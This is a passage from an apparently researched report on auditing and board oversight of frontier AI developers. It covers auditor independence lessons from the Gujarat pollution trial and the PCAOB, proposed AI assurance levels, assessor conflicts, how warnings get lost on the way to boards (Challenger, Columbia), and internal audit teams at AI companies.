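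The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest in the old one.

| Feature | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | Little oversight | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
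| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

Late in the second year, the colleges also measured a sample of plants in the old system without telling the auditors in advance. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73 percent of their readings fell in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59 percent of the plants were over the limit and 19 percent were in that band. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings in the old system falsely showed that a plant was complying.

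The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Better auditors cannot explain the result, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. Plants in the new system also cut their emissions, which were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

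Some misreporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39 percent of particle readings in the narrow band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent for the colleges.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform caused its effects, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this and explain why each part might have failed alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. Rechecks would have been a weak incentive if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have won business. A randomly assigned auditor would have skimped on measurements if the fee didn't cover them. In terms of the earlier condition, random assignment and central payment reduced *q*, the chance that an auditor loses work by being honest. Rechecks raised *p*, and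 the higher fee gave auditors more to lose.

Separating the effects of random assignment, central payment, rechecks and accuracy bonuses would have required plants with every combination of them. That makes 16 combinations with about 30 plants in each, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The researchers did find signs that the bonuses further improved accuracy in the second year, but this evidence doesn't come from a randomized comparison, and other things may have changed between the two years.

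It is also uncertain how much of the result would carry over to AI. Much of the misreporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, since an auditor who writes down a reading without taking it knows it is invented. The trial is therefore better evidence about dishonest auditors than about sincere but biased ones. The colleges could also remeasure the smoke from the same boiler and compare the result with the auditor's. A second assessor could rerun a sample of tests on an AI model, but could not measure in the same way whether the model gives a novice "serious" help. Gujarat's regulator was also willing to act on what it learned. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored them.

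### What inspectors find in US audits

The United States has had strict rules on auditor independence since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act limited the other services that auditors can sell to their clients and created a non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect audits and punish bad auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator also argued for requiring companies to change auditors periodically. Congress did not adopt this, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

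The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits every year. In 39 percent of those it inspected in 2024, it found that the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, down from 46 percent in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 percent to 20 percent.

These percentages overstate how bad the average audit is, because inspectors pick many of the riskier ones. A deficiency means that the auditor hadn't done enough to know whether the company's accounts were right, though they may still have been. But the percentages show that an auditor can satisfy the independence rules and still do poor work. Some failures may come from a wish to please the client, and others from inexperienced staff or tight deadlines. The improvement in 2024 came without any change in who pays the auditor, so quality must depend on other things too.

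AI auditing will probably have more trouble with quality than financial auditing does. Accountants have detailed standards and decades of practice, while AI assessors are still working out how to measure what models can do. An independent assessor who gives up on a test too early can clear a dangerous model, just as a biased one can.

### Proposals for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for independent AI auditing. Outside auditors would verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against set standards. They would have deep access to non-public information and would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and how it uses unreleased models internally.

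The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 rely even less on trust, and neither is feasible yet. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. To do that, the auditor would presumably need to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company runs, and that nobody had removed anything from the logs.

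The levels would partly address Desai's complaint that developers can honour the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse when their main assumptions stop being true, because a new version of a model can make a report out of date within days. But readers can't tell from a level whether the auditor hopes to keep the client, because it describes only how much the auditor examined.

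The proposed rules would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and would impose a cooling-off period on people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures and could change the audit's scope when they found something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and its board would get the full report even if the public got a shortened one.

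Disclosure is probably the weakest of these rules. Daylian Cain, Moore and Loewenstein found that it can increase bias, partly because advisers who have admitted to a conflict feel free to act on it, according to an abstract reproduced by Decision Science News. Restrictions on shopping for auditors have better support, because the Gujarat reform also took away the client's choice of auditor, although it made other changes at the same time. On payment, Brundage and colleagues say the field should "urgently" explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Gujarat's central pool is an obvious model. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and a third party could assign the auditors and pay them from it.

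Random assignment would be harder with so few assessors, because a lottery could assign a biology specialist to test a model's hacking skills. The lottery could draw only from assessors qualified for each kind of risk, but for some risks there may be only one or two.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body similar to the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would provide the rechecks that the Gujarat reform relied on. It would also need its own experts, and assessors and developers already compete for the same people.

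Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations could gain work and influence if audits became normal. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is more reserved. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, to use "where appropriate". Under that wording, a developer could decide that an outside assessment isn't appropriate for the model it is most worried about.

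Assessors have also begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI models, published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. A shared minimum could help an assessor refuse a bad contract, because the developer would have more trouble finding a reputable competitor to accept it. But the developer could still hire an assessor that doesn't follow the standard, and assessors who write their own rules have an interest in making them easy to meet.

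### The assessors' own motives

Assessors may want a particular answer too. AI safety is a small field, and people at developers and assessors have often worked or studied together or become friends. Someone who left a developer to join an assessor may still own shares in the developer. A non-profit assessor may depend on donors who give because they fear a catastrophe and who might lose interest after a run of reassuring reports. Nearly every assessor also needs developers to give it access.

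These motives can bias assessors in either direction, so an outsider can't assume that independent assessors exaggerate risk or that they understate it. Assessors who own shares or need access have a reason to write a reassuring report, and those who rely on worried donors have a reason to write an alarming one. Friendships could have either effect, depending on whether the friends work on the product or worry about AI catastrophe.

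People also choose which work to take on. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 US forensic psychologists about working on cases that could end in a death sentence. About 9 percent (18 people) said they would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and on average they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 68 percent who would work for either side or the court. Another 20 percent would take no such cases, and nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. The 9 percent is a small group, and the survey recorded what people said they would do, not what they did. Still, a similar process seems likely in AI, where worry about the dangers draws many people into safety testing.

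One reply is that a bias towards alarm is easier to catch than a bias towards reassurance. If an assessor claims that a model can break into a network, they can produce a record of the break-in, and the developer has the knowledge and the motive to find any flaw in it. The evidence that a model can't do it is only a list of failed attempts, which the developer is unlikely to challenge. The argument is weaker for alarming claims about how much a laboratory result matters in the real world, because an assessor can run a sound test in artificial conditions and then describe the result as if it had happened in real ones.

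A developer and an assessor with opposite biases may expose some of each other's mistakes, since each has a reason to check what the other would let pass. But in the motorcycle accident experiments, students with opposite interests read the same file, and many still failed to agree. A board that receives two conflicting reports must choose between them, and directors who can't judge the evidence may well choose the one that lets the company launch. Having the developer and the assessor agree beforehand on which results would count as dangerous would help, as would having a third party rerun the disputed tests.

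Share ownership is the easiest problem to solve. An assessor can make its staff sell their shares in a developer, or bar anyone who owns them from assessing that developer. It could reduce its dependence on worried donors by raising money from people with different views, or from a fund like the one in Gujarat. Friendships are harder to address, because a rule excluding everyone with friends at a developer would exclude many of the people who know how to test a model. A cooling-off period for former employees is a reasonable compromise, though the assessor loses some recent knowledge of how the developer works.

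Dependence on access may be the most serious of these motives, because it can affect even an assessor that takes no money. Early access to an unreleased model brings an assessor influence, publications and new recruits, and a developer can withhold it next time without giving a reason. In the condition for honesty, *F* is then the value of future access instead of future fees, which could be very large for an organisation that exists to test the newest models. To avoid this dependence, the assessor would need a right of access, set by a long contract or a law, that the developer can't withdraw after a bad report.

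Random rechecks would help catch errors caused by any of these motives, because whoever repeats the tests doesn't need to know why the first assessor got them wrong. The rechecks would have to cover alarming results as well as reassuring ones.

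## How bad news is lost on its way to a board, and what a direct line changes

An honest assessment helps only if the people who can stop a launch hear about it. A direct reporting line means that findings pass through fewer managers before reaching the board. It also changes whom the assessor writes for, and some experiments suggest this can make assessors more timid.

### Why people hold back bad news

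People hesitate to pass on bad news even when it isn't their fault and nobody will punish them for it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested this in 1970. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to exclude other motives, such as a reward or punishment for the messenger or an existing relationship with the recipient. Participants had to tell a stranger to phone home, where good or bad news was waiting. They were less willing to say which kind it was when the news was bad.

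Later research suggests that messengers may mainly want to avoid upsetting the recipient, and that people tell bad news more readily to an uninvolved third party than to the person it affects. If so, a tester may find it easier to tell a director about a dangerous result than to tell the colleague whose product it will delay.

Employees have further reasons to keep quiet. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs examined how organisations distort information. According to Wikisum's study notes, *Downs*, officials depend on their superiors for promotion and pay, so they benefit from passing on what superiors like to hear and leaving out what reflects badly on themselves.

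Another economist, Gordon Tullock, compared communication inside a bureaucracy to a game of whispers. In his account, quoted in Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, errors grow exponentially with the number of people who relay a message and with its complexity. Random garbling would make some reports too alarming and others too mild. Distortion from wanting to please a superior is worse for a board, because it nearly always makes reports milder.

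### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose four people stand between the testers and the board: the person who drafts the report, a manager, another executive and the chief executive. If each passes on 80 percent of the serious bad news they receive, the board hears about 41 percent of it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though each person passes on most of what they hear.

Softening adds up in the same way. If a tester puts the chance of serious misuse at 30 percent and each of the four people who pass it on lowers the figure by a fifth, the board reads about 12 percent.

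Suppose testers also have a separate channel to the board that bypasses all four, and that it works half of the time. The board misses a finding only if both routes fail. The chain fails 59 percent of the time and the channel 50 percent, so both fail about 30 percent of the time (0.59 × 0.5), and the board hears about 70 percent of the bad news.

This multiplication is valid only if the two routes fail independently, and often they won't. A tester who fears the chief executive may keep a finding out of both the official report and the channel. The two routes may also share a gatekeeper, such as a head of safety who reads everything before it goes to the directors. In the worst case, every finding that survives the chain would have come through the channel anyway, so the board hears only 50 percent of the findings.

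The table also shows what a board can conclude when it hears nothing. The table assumes that one model in five has a serious problem that the testers know about, and that nobody raises false alarms.

| Arrangement | Bad news the board hears | Chance of a serious problem if the board hears nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four people in a chain | 41% | 13% |
| Two people in a chain | 64% | 8% |
| Four people, plus a channel that fails independently | 70% | 7% |
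| Four people, plus a channel that fails for the same reasons | 50% | 11% |

Silence from the long chain is weak reassurance, since it lowers the chance of a serious problem only from 20 percent to 13.

These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2014) begin *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* by observing that little is known about how hierarchies affect managers' willingness to pass information upwards. The calculation also ignores that filtering can be useful. Some alarms that testers raise turn out to be software faults, and a board that received every false alarm would soon stop reading the reports.

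### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would fail in the cold, and wanted to wait until it was at least 53 °F (12 °C). NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, who were responsible for the boosters, challenged this advice on a conference call. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk in private. One of them urged the head of engineering to think like a manager, and the company then withdrew its objection, although its engineers had not changed their minds. The Marshall managers did not tell the senior officials who made the final decision that Thiokol had objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

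The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The engineers had spoken up, but Thiokol's managers reversed their warning, and Marshall's managers then kept the dispute to themselves. A rule that engineers' objections go to the final decision-makers in the engineers' own words would have got the warning past both groups of managers.

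The commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, have direct authority over safety throughout the agency and be independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created the office within months and adopted the recommended reporting line. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the head of the office never received that authority, and safety staff around the agency still depended on the programmes for their funding. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits US government agencies, concluded that NASA still lacked "an independent and effective safety organization".

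In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people, because a piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The investigators found that information gets "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy, abbreviated and simplified until weak warnings drop out. A few months before Columbia's launch, for example, foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster on another flight. At the safety review for the next flight, managers restated old reasons for thinking foam harmless. That flight went well, and nobody mentioned the strike at the review for Columbia's launch. The manager who chaired the team overseeing Columbia's flight later looked up the reasoning behind the earlier decision to keep flying and called it "lousy" in an email.

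Once Columbia was in orbit, engineers who suspected damage asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have proved it. An AI tester is in much the same position if they need another month to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, and their manager will grant the month only if they can already show that it can.

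The investigators proposed an independent technical authority for the shuttle. Under the recommendation, as quoted by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and headquarters would fund it directly. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, quoted by Graham Warwick in FlightGlobal. NASA had to produce a detailed plan for the authority before the shuttle flew again.

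This goes well beyond a direct reporting line, which gets a warning to people who may then ignore it. A body that controls exceptions can refuse to grant them. The power to decide what counts as an anomaly is especially relevant to AI, where much depends on who decides whether an odd test result is a warning or a fault in the test.

The evidence for such bodies is suggestive. The investigators pointed to Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, which had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It separates safety authority from the managers who worry about cost and schedule, and gives people more than one way to report a problem. They also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies US Air Force launches. The launches it checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent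 for commercial launches. But the Air Force may also have bought more proven rockets or spent more on each launch, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the checking.

### Three ways for a board to hear bad news first

When people say a board should hear bad news first, they may mean before management edits it, at the same time as management, or before the good news at a meeting. A company can adopt any of these practices without the others.

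If the testers' report goes to the directors before managers can change it, nobody can turn "we ran out of time to test this properly" into "testing found no evidence of risk". The directors also learn how confident the testers were. But they also receive the testers' mistakes, and few directors could tell that a frightening score came from a broken test. They may delay a launch unnecessarily, or grow used to false alarms and ignore a real warning. The company can reduce this problem by letting managers attach corrections without changing the original text.

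Sending the report to directors and managers at the same time protects against delay. An executive who gets a finding three weeks before the board does can ask for more tests, prepare a rebuttal, or release the model. Simultaneous delivery also lets engineers start fixing the problem at once, which they couldn't do if managers had to wait for the board. But directors will ask questions that nobody can answer yet, and managers may feel ambushed. Simultaneous delivery also achieves little if managers' comments on earlier drafts have already softened the report.

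Putting bad news at the top of the agenda takes almost no effort, and it keeps a safety finding from being left to the last five minutes of a meeting, after an hour on revenue and a launch date that everyone now takes for granted. It doesn't help if someone removed the finding before the meeting. In the motorcycle accident experiment, people who read the file before learning which side they were on made less biased predictions. Directors might likewise judge the evidence more fairly if they see it before hearing management's recommendation, but the parallel is loose because directors of an AI company already know which side the company is on.

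A company could combine all of these measures for a model that may help people make biological weapons. The testers would send the same report to the safety committee and management on the same day. Managers would have a week to add a signed response, and the committee would discuss the report and response before anyone presented the launch plan. A cyberattack in progress would need a different rule, because the engineers should hear of it within minutes, while the directors can wait an hour.

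### When having to answer to someone reduces bias

Assessors with a direct line to the board expect to have to justify their judgements to it, but this accountability often doesn't make them more careful. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied its effects since the 1980s, told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects" on judgement and choice.

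*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) distinguishes three responses to being held accountable. People who have not yet taken a position move towards the audience's view if they know it, which saves them effort. If they don't know it, they have to anticipate objections from several directions, so they examine their own reasoning more critically. People who have already committed themselves look for arguments to defend what they did.

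Timing matters for the same reason. In Tetlock's account, "preemptive self-criticism" tends to appear when people learn, before they see the evidence, that they will have to justify themselves. Someone who learns this afterwards has usually formed an opinion already and thinks about how to defend it.

Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), found that accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thinking when people know they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and don't know the audience's views. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached their judgement than about what they concluded.

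Ordinary reporting to management fails several of these conditions. Testers at a frontier developer know that the executives hope to launch, and the executives care a great deal about the outcome. A board does better only if it makes some effort. It could tell the testers before the first test that they will have to explain their methods to the safety committee, and the directors could avoid indicating which result they expect. If the committee is known to favour caution, testers who want to please it may overstate a danger. The directors of a company that needs revenue also cannot entirely hide that they would like to sell the model.

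Accountability after the event can be harmful. Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises research by Barry Staw and Frederick Fox in which people who had to answer for a decision that had gone badly tended to commit themselves further to it. This tendency was strongest among people who had insecure jobs and faced a sceptical board. A chief executive who has announced a release date and then has to explain a worrying test to hostile directors is in a similar position, and will probably defend the release. Directors would do better to ask, before the date is set, what result would stop the launch.

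Much of this research took place in laboratories, often with students who had no career at stake. One exception, *Do the Right Thing*, used staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends testing any new form of it in controlled field trials. A frontier developer could run a small trial by telling a random half of its testing teams in advance that the safety committee will question them.

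### Auditors who told the directors less

Direct reporting can soften bad news, which is the opposite of its purpose. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) had 172 experienced internal auditors assess the risk of fraud at a company. Some reported to management and others to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and auditors. Those reporting to the audit committee gave lower ratings because they saw more personal danger in giving a high one.

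One plausible reason auditors gave lower fraud ratings when reporting to the directors is that such a report has more serious consequences. An auditor can mention a suspicion to a manager informally and let the manager look into it. Telling the audit committee may start an investigation, embarrass executives the auditor still has to work with, and make the auditor look foolish if the suspicion is wrong. The auditors who reported to management may therefore have given high ratings too readily, in which case some of the difference was appropriate restraint by those who reported to the directors. But if fear of the consequences lowers ratings, it probably lowers them for real frauds too.

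Other experiments have given mixed results. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, gave 79 internal auditors from the gaming industry a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a large investment. Where the company used the auditors' department to train future managers, auditors who reported to management rated the risks closer to what management wanted than those who reported to the committee. Where it did not, the reporting line made no significant difference to the risk ratings. Yet the auditors' overall recommendations were more favourable to the investment when they went to the committee. The researchers had not expected this, but it fits the finding by Norman and colleagues.

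Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, compared career auditors with auditors on their way to management jobs, and had them report either to the chair of the audit committee or to the chief financial officer. The two kinds of auditor gave similar ratings, and the reporting line did not significantly change this. Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam (2009), in *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*, found that a strong relationship with the audit committee did not appear to affect internal auditors' willingness to report.

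The reporting line has no reliable effect of its own in these experiments, and what auditors expect from the people around them seems to matter more. Hoos and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which auditors were less objective when they hoped to become senior managers, and in which giving the board more control over those promotions also reduced their objectivity. This suggests that letting directors reward testers with better jobs could make the testers less objective. It would be safer to promise that nobody can dismiss or demote a tester over a finding without the committee's consent.

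Reporting to management still looks risky. FM Magazine's *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* describes a survey of 494 heads of internal audit in North America. More than half had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49 percent had been told to stay away from a high-risk area. The experiments measured how auditors rated a risk on paper, so they couldn't capture what happens when someone orders an auditor to delete it. A direct line to the board may well make an auditor's first draft milder but still protect the findings in it.

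### What a chief executive tells a strict board

Directors get only part of their information through direct lines. Most of the rest comes from the chief executive, who may tell them less if they are strict. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) model the chief executive's choice of how much to tell the board mathematically, based on the fact that a board both advises and supervises the chief executive and needs the same information for both.

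The company in the model has to choose one project. The chief executive would like a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and also enjoys being in charge. Sometimes only the chief executive knows which set of projects is worth investigating. In their working paper of 2005, Adams and Ferreira set out the events in this order:

1. Shareholders elect a board, and choose how independent it is.
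2. The chief executive decides whether to share the information with the board.
3. The board decides how hard to supervise, which determines the chance that it will take over the decision.
4. If the board takes over, it picks the project. If it doesn't, it gives advice and the chief executive picks.

A board that has the information supervises harder because it has more to gain by taking over. It could then choose the best project, while an uninformed board could correct the chief executive's bias but would still have to guess which project is best. A chief executive who shares information therefore gets better advice but runs a higher risk of losing control. Sharing raises that risk more when the board is more independent, because such a board finds it easier to overrule the chief executive.

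In the model, the chief executive shares the information if

*V*₀ − *V*₁ ≥ *I* × *V*₁ × (*b* − *V*₁)

*V*₀ measures the chief executive's uncertainty about the best project without informed advice, and *V*₁ measures the uncertainty that remains with that advice, so the left side is the value of the advice. On the right, *I* is the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *I* × *V*₁ is how much sharing information raises the chance that the board takes over. The bracketed term is the chief executive's loss if that happens, which equals the personal benefit of control, *b*, minus the benefit of having an informed board choose the project.

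Suppose, using invented amounts, that a board's good advice is worth $2 million to the chief executive and that losing control would cost them $20 million. If telling a friendly board bad news raises the chance of losing control by 5 percentage points, the expected cost is $1 million, which is less than the advice is worth, so the chief executive talks. With a strict board, the chance rises by 15 points and the expected cost is $3 million, so the chief executive keeps quiet. The strict board then knows less and may supervise worse than the friendly one would have.

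In the model, shareholders sometimes do best with a board that is less independent than they would otherwise like, because the information the chief executive shares with it benefits them more than extra strictness would. A chief executive who cares little about control will share information even with a fully independent board. One who cares a great deal would share it only with a board so lenient that shareholders may prefer a strict board that is told nothing.

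Adams and Ferreira reach a different conclusion for directors who only supervise. If one body advises and another supervises, and the two don't share what they learn, the chief executive can talk openly to the advisers. In that case, Adams and Ferreira conclude, the supervisors should be fully independent, and they suggest that the same holds for audit committees. A safety committee that gives no business advice would be in the same position. But a chief executive who values control highly tells such a committee nothing, so it can supervise effectively only when it gets the information some other way. Adams and Ferreira write that greater independence is not enough "unless boards are given better access to information", which a direct line from the testers would provide.

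Two of the model's assumptions matter for AI. The first is that the chief executive gets the information automatically and at no cost, whereas a frontier developer learns what its AI system can do only by paying for tests. An executive who expects every result to go straight to the directors might decide not to order the most worrying test. A board could prevent this by approving the list of tests. The second assumption is that a board should be judged by the company's value, which leaves out harm to people outside the company. If their safety counted too, a strict board could be worthwhile even where it costs shareholders money.

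### Whether structure or culture comes first

Those who put culture first argue that a channel is useless if people are afraid to use it. When Columbia flew, NASA had an anonymous system for reporting safety concerns, and it told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in interviews that dissenting opinions had difficulty moving up through the agency. The auditors who gave the audit committee lower ratings also had a direct line. In the earlier arithmetic, if fear cuts the separate channel's success rate from 50 percent to 10 percent, the board hears 47 percent of the bad news, only slightly more than the 41 percent with no separate channel.

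A good culture can get more bad news to the board than a direct line that people are afraid to use. If each of the four people in the chain passed on 90 percent of the bad news instead of 80, the board would hear 66 percent with no change to the organisation chart. At Naval Reactors, leaders encourage minority opinions, and when nobody offers one, managers have to examine the decision critically themselves. This addresses the reluctance that Rosen and Tesser observed, because a person who is expected to object doesn't have to volunteer to deliver bad news.

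The case for structure is that a safety culture is hard to maintain when money is short. NASA once had a reputation for the finest safety engineering in the world. It then cut safety jobs, moved work to contractors and let the shuttle programme decide how much checking it needed. The investigators described the erosion of its safety checks as slow and unintentional. Staff who valued safety could do little about this while the programme they checked paid for their work. A protected budget and a well-drafted right to address the board stay in place even if current managers or a new chief executive dislike criticism.

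The investigators blamed both NASA's structure and its culture. They wanted NASA to move authority and money first, as a step towards a different culture under good leadership. That order seems sensible for an AI company too, because directors can change a reporting line quickly but can't order people to stop being afraid. The new line will change little, though, if the first person to use it suffers for it. Colleagues will judge the line more by whether that person still gets interesting work a year later than by the policy.

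A board can also find out whether bad news is reaching it. Each quarter, it could have someone outside management take a random sample of alarming test results from the company's records and check how many reached the directors and in what form. If the sample contained 20 serious findings and the directors had heard of eight, they would know that a lack of bad news is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

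## Internal audit and board safety committees at AI companies

Checking whether alarming results reach the directors requires someone who can search the company's records without management's permission. In most listed companies, the internal audit team can do this. OpenAI and Anthropic also have less common oversight bodies above management. OpenAI has a safety committee that can stop a launch, and Anthropic has a trust, separate from its board, that sees its risk reports.

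### The case for an internal audit team

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposed internal audit teams for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Based on public information, Schuett thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had no such team. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, seemed to have one, as did Meta, Nvidia and several large banks and airlines.

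His main argument is that part-time directors depend on executives who may play down the risks of a launch, so the board should hear from both a chief risk officer and the head of internal audit. The risk officer, who belongs to management, reports how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit reports how far the board can trust that assessment. For example, the risk officer might say that a model gives no serious help with biological weapons. The auditor, even without knowing whether the model is dangerous, could report that the testers allowed only one attempt at each task and stopped two weeks early.

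Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could receive complaints from staff. Suppose an engineer believes that a model shows signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire anyone who says so. The engineer could go to the auditors, who don't answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer wouldn't have to reveal dangerous technical details to outsiders.

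Another benefit he lists is that a company with an audit team looks more responsible. This is a weaker reason to want one, because a company can get the good publicity even if the team never finds anything.

Schuett concedes that there is little evidence for the benefits he expects, and calls them "somewhat speculative". Studies from other industries link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud, but none of them tested whether it gives the board of an AI company a more accurate picture of risk. He also cites a survey in which 86 percent of 51 experts agreed that AI companies should have an internal audit team, but this only shows that the idea is popular. The experiment in which auditors gave lower fraud ratings when they reported to directors is a further reason for caution.

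An audit team would also slow the company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks that auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods and that repeating the work could have taken weeks or months more. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for OpenAI, since a rushed release can be expensive, but the managers responsible for a launch may disagree.

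An internal audit team's value depends on its members, and Schuett doubts that anyone has all the qualities he wants. A company could teach AI to experienced auditors, who may be used to looking for legal risks rather than catastrophic ones, or teach auditing to AI specialists, who may not know how to persuade a reluctant executive. He recommends a mixture of both. To save money, a company could ask one or two employees to audit part-time, but this conflicts with his advice that auditors should have no other role. An employee who also works on the product would have to criticise their own colleagues.

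Schuett warns that internal audit is only one layer of defence, though he doubts people would rely on it too much. He may be right about staff, who can see what the auditors do, but directors and regulators could easily take the existence of an audit team as evidence that somebody has checked the risk report.

### How to build one

Under Schuett's plan, the head of internal audit reports directly to the board, ideally to its audit committee. The head keeps senior management informed, but management may not interfere. A written charter sets out what the audit team can examine, and if someone refuses to hand over a document, the head tells the board.

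This independence would be weak if the chief executive could fire the team's head. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main international body, the team's independence includes board approval of the head's appointment, removal and pay. Pay matters because a head of audit whose bonus depends on the chief executive still has a reason to write a gentle report. The accord has no equivalent rule.

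Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out what the team would examine. They divide audits into three levels:

- A model-level audit checks whether tests reveal what the model can really do and whether its filters block dangerous requests.
- A system-level audit covers the technology and routines around the model, such as who can use an unreleased version and whether staff would notice an attack.
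- A governance-level audit asks whether the right people made each decision with the right information.

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the filters. Governance-level audits are cheaper and their findings last longer, but the auditors may find good procedures in a company that doesn't follow them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a US credit-reporting company that had policies and risk registers but left a known software flaw unrepaired before its huge data breach in 2017.

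To catch motivated reasoning in a risk report, auditors would need to examine both how the report was written and how the tests were run. Minutes and emails could show that a manager asked for a sentence to be softened, but only someone who understands the tests could see that the testers had given up too early.

The board approves the audit plan, which lists what the team will examine over the next year or so. In a sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, the team spends 100 working days on tests of a model's hacking ability, 100 on the filters and 80 on the company's response to incidents. One person works about 220 days a year, so these three audits would need more than one auditor. Schuett suggests starting with a head and two auditors, which would leave some time for unplanned work.

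Timing is a bigger problem than staffing. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of the tests would have to cover about three releases. They suggest revising the audit plan during the year and doing quick reviews when something unexpected happens. A quick review still takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases. If it starts when testing ends, the directors must either delay the launch or decide without the review.

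Continuous auditing is faster. Software could check every day whether anyone had switched off a filter, or flag each test that staff had rerun, which would expose testers who recheck only alarming results. But the software can't judge whether a model's help is "serious", and someone has to check that the software works.

A company can hire its own auditors, pay an outside firm, or combine the two. Internal auditors can review secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may see the company as judging its own work. An outside firm can start sooner, though it knows less about how the company works and may also want to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. The arrangement can change as the company grows. Monzo, a British bank, relied entirely on an outside firm for internal auditing in 2018 but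 did most of it in-house by 2024.

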